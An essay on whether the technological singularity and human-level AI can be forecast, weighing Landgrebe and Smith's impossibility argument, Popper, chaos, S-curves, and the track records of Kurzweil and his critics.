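Allen and Greaves thought that a singularity might happen one day. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that it is impossible. They say that engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow. Simplified, their argument runs as follows:

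1. Human-level AI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore, human-level AI is impossible.

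They add that a singularity would require a machine that could design a more intelligent one and persuade people to help. They argue that only a machine with human-level intelligence could do this, so a singularity is impossible too.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that we cannot use the laws of physics to calculate what a complex system will do, though they do not claim that minds break those laws or are hypercomputers. They regard turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fluid, as one of the simplest examples. A complex system takes in energy from outside, its behavior depends on its surroundings and history, and the ways its parts interact can change. Small differences can grow until they alter the outcome. Averages from past observations are therefore a poor guide to what the system will do next. Their example is conversation: after a few exchanges, there are more possible conversations than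 stars in the galaxy, so no collection of training data could represent them all.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, what would break a law of physics, and what is mathematically impossible, such as a program that solves the halting problem. They argue that human-level AI is impossible mainly in the mathematical sense, and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They concede that someone might imagine a new kind of mathematics that could model the brain, but say that this would be a greater advance than the invention of calculus. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith adds, "We are not holding our breath."

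### Rapaport's objections

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown at most that nobody now knows how to model complex systems, not that nobody ever could. They cite the failure of existing methods and the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, but unlike Turing in his proof about the halting problem, they don't derive a contradiction from the assumption that someone could succeed. Rapaport suggests that physicists before Newton could have made the same argument against understanding motion.

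Rapaport also questions whether AI has to emulate the brain. A machine might do what the brain does by a different method. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. The machine would not have to be perfect either. Every model leaves things out, including the mental models that people manage fairly well with. A self-driving car is useful if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if nobody can prove that it will never crash.

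Landgrebe and Smith answered that their argument does not assume perfection. They said that mathematics can describe only regularities, and that complex systems are too irregular for it. They added that nobody can model even a parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem on the first attempt. When Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with thinking, they replied that blood flow is turbulent in the vessels that supply the brain's neurons.

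This answer supports the claim that people cannot model the brain, but the argument also depends on there being no other way to build an intelligent machine. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without modeling a grandmaster's brain.

The argument also wrongly assumes that producing a kind of behavior requires predicting a particular case of it. A weather model can simulate realistic storms without being able to predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year. Similarly, a machine can write a correct proof without predicting what a particular mathematician would write.

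The philosopher Jonathan Simon reviewed the book favorably and called its main argument original (Simon 2023). He has since raised the further objection that people manage in a complicated world without accurate models of all the complex systems around them, so a computer might manage without them too. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this would defeat an argument based on how people cope, but say they never made that argument.

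### What engineers did instead

In 2012, a year after Allen and Greaves's essay, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and AI research began to change direction. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, loosely inspired by connections between neurons. Engineers train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, without programming in a theory of grammar or thought. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Further training rewards the model for useful answers and correct solutions. The Hat Cupboard, a newsletter, cites the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's remark that people discovered the methods behind ChatGPT in practice, without a theory to explain why they work.

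Kurzweil expected scientists to extract the brain's methods region by region, but developers did not build the leading AI systems this way. Neuroscience contributed some early ideas, but the main training algorithm came from calculus, and it is still unclear whether brains do anything similar. Kurzweil was closer to the truth about the size of the design. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published nanoGPT, a program of about 600 lines that defines and trains a language model with 124 million adjustable numbers. Most of the finished model's complexity comes from the data. But like the genome, the short program depends on something much larger to carry it out, in this case a software library called PyTorch.

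Allen and Greaves held that the software for a singularity would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition. There has been no singularity, so nobody has refuted this outright. But trial and error has gone much further than they expected. AI systems now prove famous conjectures and write most of the code at leading AI companies, though researchers still only partly understand how brains or these systems work.

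Landgrebe and Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the same core argument and also apply it to language models. They argue that a language model is not generally intelligent because it can respond only to prompts related to its training data, whereas intelligence means dealing with new situations.

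Recent mathematics is strong evidence against this. No training data contained a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a faster algorithm for 3SUM, because nobody had found either. Landgrebe and Smith follow the philosopher Max Scheler in defining intelligent behavior as solving a new problem suddenly, without trial and error, so they could reply that the models found these results by trial and error. Claude did produce 14 million tokens before it found its algorithm for 3-SAT. But human mathematicians also spend years on ideas that fail, so by this definition much of their best work would not be intelligent either.

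### Where understanding could still matter

Rapaport agreed in 2024 that language models lacked important abilities, including reasoning, planning, remembering and revising their beliefs. He saw these gaps as research problems rather than permanent barriers. The list is now out of date, since AI systems reason through long proofs and plan software projects that would take a skilled person many hours.

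People still learn language from far less text than language models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much language. The comparison is not entirely fair, because children also learn by seeing, touching and moving. Robots also lag behind animals at getting around and looking after themselves in unfamiliar places, which gives some support to Landgrebe and Smith's remark about crows.

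A better understanding of the brain might help with both problems. Forethought estimates that making software as efficient as the brain would be equivalent to having 100,000 times more computing power, so the gain could be large. If the complexity brake delays that understanding, researchers will lose one possible way to speed up AI progress, but they can still improve AI in other ways.

The brake matters more for another part of Kurzweil's forecast, in which nanotechnology connects human brains to virtual neurons in the cloud. Engineers building such a connection cannot avoid the brain's complexity, because the device has to work with the brain as it is. They also cannot rely on trial and error as much as companies that train neural networks do, because they would be experimenting on patients' brains rather than on networks they can discard and replace.

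## Can anyone forecast discoveries that have not been made?

Kurzweil's forecast depends on inventions that do not exist yet, such as practical reversible computers and devices that connect brains to the cloud. Some critics argue that nobody can forecast such things, because anyone who knew exactly what an invention would be would already have invented it. They are right about the details of future discoveries, but people can sometimes predict what a technology will do without knowing how it will work. The limits on prediction are also as much a reason to doubt confident claims that these inventions will never arrive as to doubt confident dates for their arrival.

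### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case against predicting history in *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course, and his main target was Marxism. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the preface he wrote in 1957. Popper says there that he had at first shown only that historicism was a poor method, but had since refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". His argument has five steps:

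1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theory of history that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicists are looking for such a theory, so historicism fails.

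The second step is decisive. Popper argues that if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will know only tomorrow. For example, anyone who had described the new 3-SAT algorithm step by step in 2025 would have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that year.

Popper accepted that this argument was not a proof, but said he had one, meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine that tried to calculate its own next result would have to account for that calculation too, so its answer would come too late to be a prediction. The proof appeared in *The Open Universe* in 1982, although Popper had finished the text by 1962, according to a London Review of Books piece of the same name.

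In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known how much food production would increase because of later discoveries. McDonough adds that Karl Marx helped to defeat his own forecast of revolution, because capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and change their practices to prevent one.

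### What Popper's argument leaves open

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it. Suppose a professor tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Logic alone likewise does not show that there will be important unexpected discoveries. We have good reason to expect some based on the past, but this is ordinary evidence, which may be stronger for some fields than for others.

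People can also foresee a discovery in outline. According to Mises Wire, some people predicted television in the early twentieth century without knowing how to build one. The chemist Dmitri Mendeleev was more specific. In 1871 he predicted that chemists would find an element with an atomic weight of about 72 and a density 5.5 times that of water. Fifteen years later Clemens Winkler discovered germanium, which has an atomic weight of 72.6 and a density of 5.3. Mendeleev predicted the element from a gap in his periodic table, but he couldn't use the table to predict when it would be found.

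Kurzweil's forecast is also an outline. He predicts that a program will make a machine as intelligent as a person by 2029, but he does not describe the program. Popper conceded that his argument does not rule out every social prediction. Economists, for example, can still predict what will happen under certain conditions. The argument applies only as far as new knowledge affects the outcome. Kurzweil's forecast depends on new knowledge more than most do, but a critic still has to show that the outcome depends on details nobody can foresee.

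### Laws and trends

Popper's other objection to historicism is a bigger problem for Kurzweil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy an eclipse because they know the laws of motion and where the sun, the Earth and the moon are now. Popper thought such long-term prophecies were possible only for systems that are isolated, repetitive and unchanging in their general behavior, and human society is none of these.

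A scientific law applies wherever its conditions hold, whereas a trend only describes what has happened in a particular place over a particular period and may stop when conditions change. Marx claimed that societies accumulate more and more means of production, such as factories and machines. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper points out that we would hardly expect this to continue if the population were shrinking rapidly. Historicists forget such conditions and treat the trend as if nothing could stop it. Popper also doubted that studying a single historical process could reveal its future, just as someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not predict that it would become a butterfly.

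By this standard, the law of accelerating returns is a trend. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil presented it as a way to "organize these observations", which is a fair description. But according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil treats the trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. Perone makes a similar complaint about futurists in general in *The same old historicism, now on AI*. He objects only to the claim that their predictions are scientific, not to the predictions themselves.

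Kurzweil can answer that his trend has continued through many changes of conditions, including two world wars, a depression and four changes of technology. This is good evidence that it is robust. But some conditions stayed the same throughout. For example, computers used only a small share of the world's electricity, and that will change if computing keeps growing at the rate he expects.

Popper recommended imagining the conditions under which a trend would disappear. Whitfill and colleagues did something like this when they calculated how much AI progress would slow if spending on computing power grew more slowly. Their forecast is conditional, so it can be useful even to someone who doubts that spending will slow.

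### A question that no predictor can answer

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. If it could also do the necessary calculations, it would know everything about the future. Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it was predicting.

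In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), the physicist David Wolpert proves that no device can correctly answer every yes-or-no question about the world, whether the device is a computer, a measuring instrument or a person. The proof amounts to asking the device, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no.

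The proof makes no assumptions about the laws of physics. It would hold even in a finite, deterministic universe, and it would apply to hypercomputers and to machines that send signals faster than light. Adding a second device to answer the questions the first cannot answer does not help, because the pair counts as a single device, and there is some question that it cannot answer either.

A separate device may be able to predict the first one's answer. But Wolpert also proved that if two devices can be set up independently of each other, they cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and ask Alice whether Bob will answer no. One of them must be wrong. If Bob says yes and is right, Alice has also said yes, so she wrongly predicted that Bob would say no. If Bob says no and is right, Alice has also said no, so she wrongly predicted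 that he would say yes.

These theorems rule out a predictor that is guaranteed to be right about everything, but not one that is always right about eclipses or usually right about the weather. They also give no reason to think that forecasters cannot predict the date of human-level AI.

### Chaos

Chaos limits predictions about particular systems. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If the first measurement has an error of δ, the error after a time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the time until this happens:

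T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

When errors grow exponentially, much better measurements extend a forecast only a little. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, with errors growing about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 meters in the Earth's position today would grow in 100 million years to 150 million kilometers, the Earth's distance from the sun. Measuring the position a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only 30 million years.

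Even the solar system, Popper's example of a predictable system, is unpredictable in the long run, though astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. The weather is much less predictable. If errors double every two days and start at 1% of the level that makes a forecast useless, a forecast stays useful for about 13 days.

We can't use the formula to calculate how far ahead anyone can forecast AI, because nobody has measured λ for scientific research or even settled which quantities would describe its state. Chaos also affects averages much less than individual events. For example, we can be confident that New York will be warmer next July than next January.

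### Computational irreducibility

Some processes may be unpredictable even when we know their starting conditions exactly. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through essentially every step.

One of his examples, called Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells that has a single black cell in the middle. A simple rule produces each new row from the last. A cell turns black in either of two cases:

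- Its left neighbor was black, and the cell and its right neighbor were both white.
- Its left neighbor was white, and the cell or its right neighbor was black.

The colors in the middle column look random. The obvious way to find the billionth one is to work out all the rows before it. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a much faster way. Some other rules have shortcuts. If a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbors was black, the cells form a regular pattern of triangles, and a formula gives the color of any cell in any row directly.

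If scientific research is irreducible, finding out exactly what scientists will discover takes about as much work as discovering it. This would support the second step of Popper's argument. But someone can predict an overall feature of an irreducible process without predicting its details. Almost exactly half of the first billion cells in Rule 30's middle column are black, and anyone could have guessed this from the first thousand.

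Irreducibility means that the steps of a process can't be skipped, but they can still be done faster. AI systems that did research very quickly could therefore make discoveries early, including ones nobody could have predicted.

### Kurzweil's gas analogy

In the chapter that Alan reprints, Kurzweil argues that the overall capability of information technology is predictable, though he agrees that it is very hard to predict which company, product or technical standard will succeed. He compares it to a gas, whose behavior as a whole can be reliably predicted from the laws of thermodynamics even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

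The pressure of a gas is steady because it comes from so many molecules, moving almost independently, that their random differences nearly cancel out. The total of N independent contributions of similar size typically varies by a fraction of about 1/√N. A liter of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, so its pressure varies by about six parts in a trillion. With 100 research projects the variation would be about 10%, and with ten it would be more than 30%.

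The few companies that develop the most advanced AI use similar chips and methods, so their successes and failures are not independent and would cancel out even less. Unlike a single molecule in a gas, one project can also change the direction of all the others, as the neural network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 did.

A gas also has a theory that explains its averages. For an ideal gas, pV = NkT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, k Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. Physicists can derive this from the motion of the molecules and use it to work out what happens when conditions change. For example, if the absolute temperature doubles in a sealed, rigid container, so does the pressure.

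Kurzweil has a theory of sorts, in which better computers help people learn how to build better computers. But he has to estimate the speed of this process from past data, and his theory does not explain why the speed should stay the same. Unlike Boltzmann's constant, it has changed. By his own figures, the doubling time of computing power per dollar fell from three years to one and then rose to sixteen months.

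A social average can hold steady for decades, as if it followed a law, and then change. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that car accidents killed about 24 Americans per 100,000 each year for some sixty years from the mid-1920s, although cars, roads and traffic laws changed enormously. During that period the death rate seemed to fit Kurzweil's analogy, because it stayed steady even though nobody could have predicted the individual accidents. It later fell to about half that level.

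People, unlike molecules, also react to forecasts. For decades chipmakers planned new products to keep up with Moore's law, which helped make it come true. Kurzweil's forecast could attract investment that speeds up AI, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

Even without a theory, a trend can be a useful guide. In 2016 Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied 53 technologies, treating each as a steady exponential trend with random shocks that add up over time. In the simplest version of their model, a forecast for τ years ahead, based on m years of data, has a typical error of

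K · √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a year's shock on a logarithmic scale. The first term under the square root comes from future shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the trend itself. If K is 0.2, or roughly 20% a year, a 25-year forecast based on 25 years of data will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. When computing power doubles every sixteen months, an error of that size amounts to less than three years of progress. This supports Kurzweil's view that large errors in his estimates shift his dates by relatively few years. But the calculation assumes the underlying trend continues, which Popper would question.

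### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

A trend that is about to level off can look exactly like one that is not. The formula for a logistic curve is

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, a sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the time at which the curve is halfway to the ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential Me^(a(t − t₀)). Dividing the first formula by the second shows that when the logistic curve has reached a given fraction of its ceiling, it is below the exponential by the same fraction, so at 1% of its ceiling it is only 1% below.

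Suppose one forecaster thinks the ceiling for computing power per dollar is 100 times today's level, and another thinks it is a million times. Their curves differ by about 1% today. Computers on sale in the same year differ by much more than that, so nobody can tell from the data who is right, even though one forecast allows 10,000 times as much further growth as the other.

By the time a logistic curve bends visibly away from an exponential, fewer than three doublings remain before its ceiling. Modis considers the difference clear once the exponential is 15% higher, which happens when the logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling. A technology with a doubling time of sixteen months would take about five years to grow from 1% to 13%.

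A forecaster therefore has to find the ceiling some other way. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps doubling until it reaches a physical limit. He writes that this works for many hundreds of cycles, but a few kilograms of uranium contain only about 10^25 atoms, so doubling from a single atom would use them all up in about 83 cycles. A physicist can calculate this limit in advance from the number of atoms, but could not detect it by measuring the first 70 doublings. Estimates of the limits of computer chips likewise come from physics and engineering, not from past growth.

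### Modis's S-curves

Modis nevertheless argues that the ceilings on Kurzweil's trends are close. In his view, every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve, and a growth process has no serious effect on society until it reaches roughly 10% of its ceiling. A technology would therefore have only about tenfold growth left by the time people notice its effects. His examples are American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, which he puts at 7% to 13% of their ceilings when they began to matter.

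This is weak evidence, because Modis chose when each one began to matter. For chips he also had to assume a ceiling. He expected at most three more doublings, and saw Intel's forthcoming Poulson processor as a sign that growth was slowing. Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors, and by 2022 the best chips had 114 billion, about 37 times as many.

Modis's work on population shows how hard it is to estimate a ceiling from early data. A logistic curve fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 stays below 10 billion people until at least 2100. A curve fitted to the whole period since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. Modis gives the second ceiling an uncertainty of up to 75% in either direction, but even the bottom of that range is more than 40 times 10 billion. He suggests both curves could be right if new periods of growth follow the present one.

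Kurzweil similarly suggests that in technology, each method's S-curve gives way to another. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves usually forms one larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves, but the number of elements to find was limited. Modis may be right, but the ceiling of the larger curve is no easier to predict.

Modis also collected the data behind one of the main charts in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He combined lists of the most important events since the big bang and found 28 clusters, which he called milestones. The latest was the arrival of the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that all the milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then used these assumptions to calculate how much change each milestone had brought.

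An exponential curve and a logistic curve fit these data almost equally well. If change per milestone grows exponentially, each milestone brings about twice as much change as the last, and the next follows in about half the time. New milestones would have arrived in 2009, 2015 and 2018. By 2022 they would have been arriving every six days, and change would have become infinite less than a year later. If growth is logistic, the pace of change peaked in the 1990s, and the next milestones are due in 2033 and 2078.

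Change did not become infinite, but this does not show that the logistic curve is right. Someone could argue that AI capable of original mathematics is a milestone that came well before 2033. Modis himself suggests that the acceleration might be an illusion, because people remember recent events better and think they are more important.

### Confident dates and confident denials

If nobody can predict discoveries, nobody can be sure that a particular discovery will not happen either. A critic who says that no one will build a human-level machine by 2045 is also forecasting the growth of knowledge.

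In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state busy beaver value, and was proved wrong 34 years later. Modis calls forecasts several centuries ahead more suitable for fantasy, yet says he would not hesitate to extend to the year 2700 his assurance that superhuman machines pose no threat.

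A theorem can rule out an invention even when future discoveries are unpredictable. For example, we know that nobody will write a program that solves the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith wanted to put human-level AI in the same category, but they did not derive a contradiction. Without a proof of impossibility, unpredictability makes both early and late dates more plausible, and gives no reason to prefer the late ones.

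### Forecasting life after the singularity

Under some definitions of the singularity, people living before it cannot foresee what follows. Someone who accepts such a definition can still consistently predict when the singularity will begin, just as meteorologists know roughly when their forecasts will stop being useful. But that person cannot also claim to know what life will be like afterward.

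Kurzweil compares the singularity to an event horizon, yet he describes what lies beyond it in some detail. He expects people to merge with their machines, become a billion times more intelligent, and eventually turn much of the matter in the solar system into computers. This is not a contradiction, because he wrote in 2006 that seeing past the event horizon is difficult but not impossible. But if it is difficult, we should have less confidence in these descriptions than in his forecasts for the next few years, because the descriptions depend on what minds far more capable than ours will discover and what they will want.

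We can say more about what such minds could not do. Unless our understanding of physics is wrong, they could not send signals faster than light or erase information without giving off heat. They also could not build a device that always predicted its own answers. But these limits leave them an enormous range of choices, and we have no comparable laws for predicting which they would make.

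## How have the forecasts and the doubts turned out so far?

Kurzweil's predictions have come true less often than he says, but his date for human-level AI looks far more plausible now than it did in 1999. Most of the doubters who gave dates expected slower progress than there has been. Errors on both sides usually came from misjudging how fast a technology would improve or how many people would want it, and hardly any came from a limit on what computers can do.

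### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", because they were only a few years from coming true and he had made his predictions by decade. Counting both groups, he put his success rate at 86%. AI for Good, a United Nations website, has since quoted him as saying that "86% were correct to the year", but by his own 2010 count only 78% were.

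Earlier in 2010, Kurzweil had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them correct or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wanted a more independent verdict. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided the book's claims about 2009 into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group did the same through Youtopia, a website where people collected points for volunteer work. In 2020, Armstrong had 34 volunteers rate 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 in the same way.

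| Judges | Predictions | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

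The percentages depend partly on how the judges divide the text into predictions. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves separately lets a safe prediction that came true offset a bold one that failed. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in computer speed, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

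Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. But nobody has worked out what score chance would give. One reader suggested that the volunteers might not have known about some existing technologies, while Kurzweil might have overestimated how widespread they were.

### Loose wording

In the IEEE Spectrum article, the science journalist John Rennie complains that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to refute. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to build into clothing and the surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would do much of the work of computers, it was already becoming true when he said it, because BlackBerry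 and Palm smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

Rennie also objects that Kurzweil reads his own words strictly or loosely, whichever helps his case. When critics said that displays projecting images onto the eye had not arrived, Kurzweil answered that a few existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had also predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he defended this by counting phones in shirt pockets and music players worn as pins.

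Some of Ray Kurzweil's correct predictions were less original than they seem. In his 1990 book, he predicted that portable computers would connect people to libraries and information services around the world. IEEE Spectrum notes that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Other predictions were clear and could easily have failed. In the same book, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

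### What kind of mistakes did he make?

Armstrong's 2020 volunteers unanimously judged five of Kurzweil's predictions false, all of them about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. Companies could build headsets by 2019, but they were awkward and few people wanted to use them for calls. Kurzweil also predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. This was false in 2019 but true for a while in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools and gave people a reason to use technology that was already available.

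Kurzweil was badly wrong about the pace of medicine. In his 2001 essay he wrote that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. US life expectancy was about the same in 2019 as in 2011. By 2016 he expected to see that rate around 2029, so the predicted wait had grown from ten years to thirteen.

Kurzweil's forecast of computer hardware was also too optimistic. He projected in the essay that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he gave the latest figure on his chart as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. At that price, $1,000 buys about 1.35 × 10^14, roughly 150 times less than he had projected. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, the projection was almost ten years early.

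This error has more to do with a limit of computation than his others do, because overheating has held back chip speeds since the early 2000s. But that limit applies to one kind of chip, and physics allows far more efficient ones.

Kurzweil did better on software. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out in a comment that speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for everyday use shortly before 2020, roughly as Kurzweil's book predicted for 2019, although the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect it.

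### Where the 2029 forecast stands

Kurzweil has not changed his date for human-level AI. TeamDay's *Why Ray Kurzweil’s 30-Year Predictions Keep Landing* quotes an interview in which he said "I still predict 2029" and added that people would not be convinced in 2026. In the statement that Fortune printed in November, he said that people had already put language and purpose inside a machine, which is a weaker claim than saying machines have reached human level.

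In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, meaning that the forecast date recedes as time passes. Kurzweil's predictions about life expectancy have receded in this way, but his date for human-level AI has stayed at 2029, which was thirty years away in 1999 and is about three years away now.

Machines have already passed Turing's test by a loose standard. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with Kapor requires each judge to interview the machine for two hours, which gives the judge time to look for gaps in its knowledge and memory that a short chat would not reveal.

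If Kurzweil is right about 2029, that will not show that his reasoning was right. He told Science Friday that he chose the date by assuming that human abilities require about a trillion calculations per second. That is far below the essay's figure for the brain, so his estimate of the computing power needed has changed more than his date. He also expected the software for AI to come from studying the brain, but the software for today's AI did not.

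### Doubters who can be checked

Many objections to the singularity give no date or test by which they could be checked. In 2008, for example, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity. He was judging the evidence available then, so no later event could show that his judgment was wrong.

In 2016, Walsh estimated that superhuman AI was thirty or forty years away, which would put it between 2046 and 2056. It is too early to judge that estimate, but it is later than many experts now expect and surprisingly close to Kurzweil's 2045. The two men disagree much more about how fast machines will improve after reaching human level than about when they will surpass it.

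In 2012, Bringsjord and his co-authors, who called belief in the singularity a matter of faith, proposed testing whether a computer could write a program when given a simple function in ordinary mathematical notation. Vinge replied that this sounded feasible with the software of the time. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex could write short programs from descriptions in English, though it solved only about 29% of the problems in one test on its first try. Today's AI does far better. Bringsjord and his co-authors hadn't predicted when a machine would pass their test, so they didn't get a forecast wrong. But they had complained that there was no evidence of progress toward superhuman machines, and by their own test, there now is some.

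An earlier group of doubters may have placed human-level AI much too far in the future. In LifeArchitect.ai's *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says that in 2000 Stanford invited several hundred AI experts to discuss his forecast. He recalls that about 80% agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take a hundred years. His recollection is weaker evidence than a published survey.

### Aaronson's "The Singularity Is Far"

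Aaronson studies the limits of computation, but he hardly used them in his case against Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), he accepted that the singularity was compatible with the known laws of physics and might even happen if humans survived long enough. He doubted that it would happen before 2045, or even before 2300.

One reason was human folly. Kurzweil saw steady progress with a few interruptions, but Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" against a background of malice, stupidity and greed. He thought people were exhausting the Earth's resources and might destroy their civilization.

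Aaronson also based his view on his experience of research. In complexity theory, people can state a problem exactly and still have no idea how to solve it, and even the greatest mathematicians could not say how far they were from proving Fermat's Last Theorem. He had also worked on AI, including a team of soccer-playing robots, and thought the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go. He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

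He used computability theory to question whether superhuman machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Above a fairly low threshold, any computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. If minds are like computers in this respect, people could still follow a superhuman machine's thoughts, but only extremely slowly. This argument is about what a singularity would be like, not whether one will happen.

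Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He pointed out that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off, or impossible, when they were five years off. His argument showed that a feeling of difficulty is a poor guide to when AI will arrive, but not that AI was near.

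Eighteen years later, a wait of centuries looks very unlikely unless something stops AI research. Aaronson misjudged the pace just after explaining why nobody could estimate such distances. His worry about human folly is harder to assess, because a civilization that has survived so far may still destroy itself.

In 2022 Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a blog post on November 25, 2026, he wrote that using AI to find new results had become standard in his field. He said one AI-assisted paper would have been a top result of 2025, but he had almost forgotten it within days.

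### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Forecasts from the last two years are easier to check because most concern numbers. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups with eighteen months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

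| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
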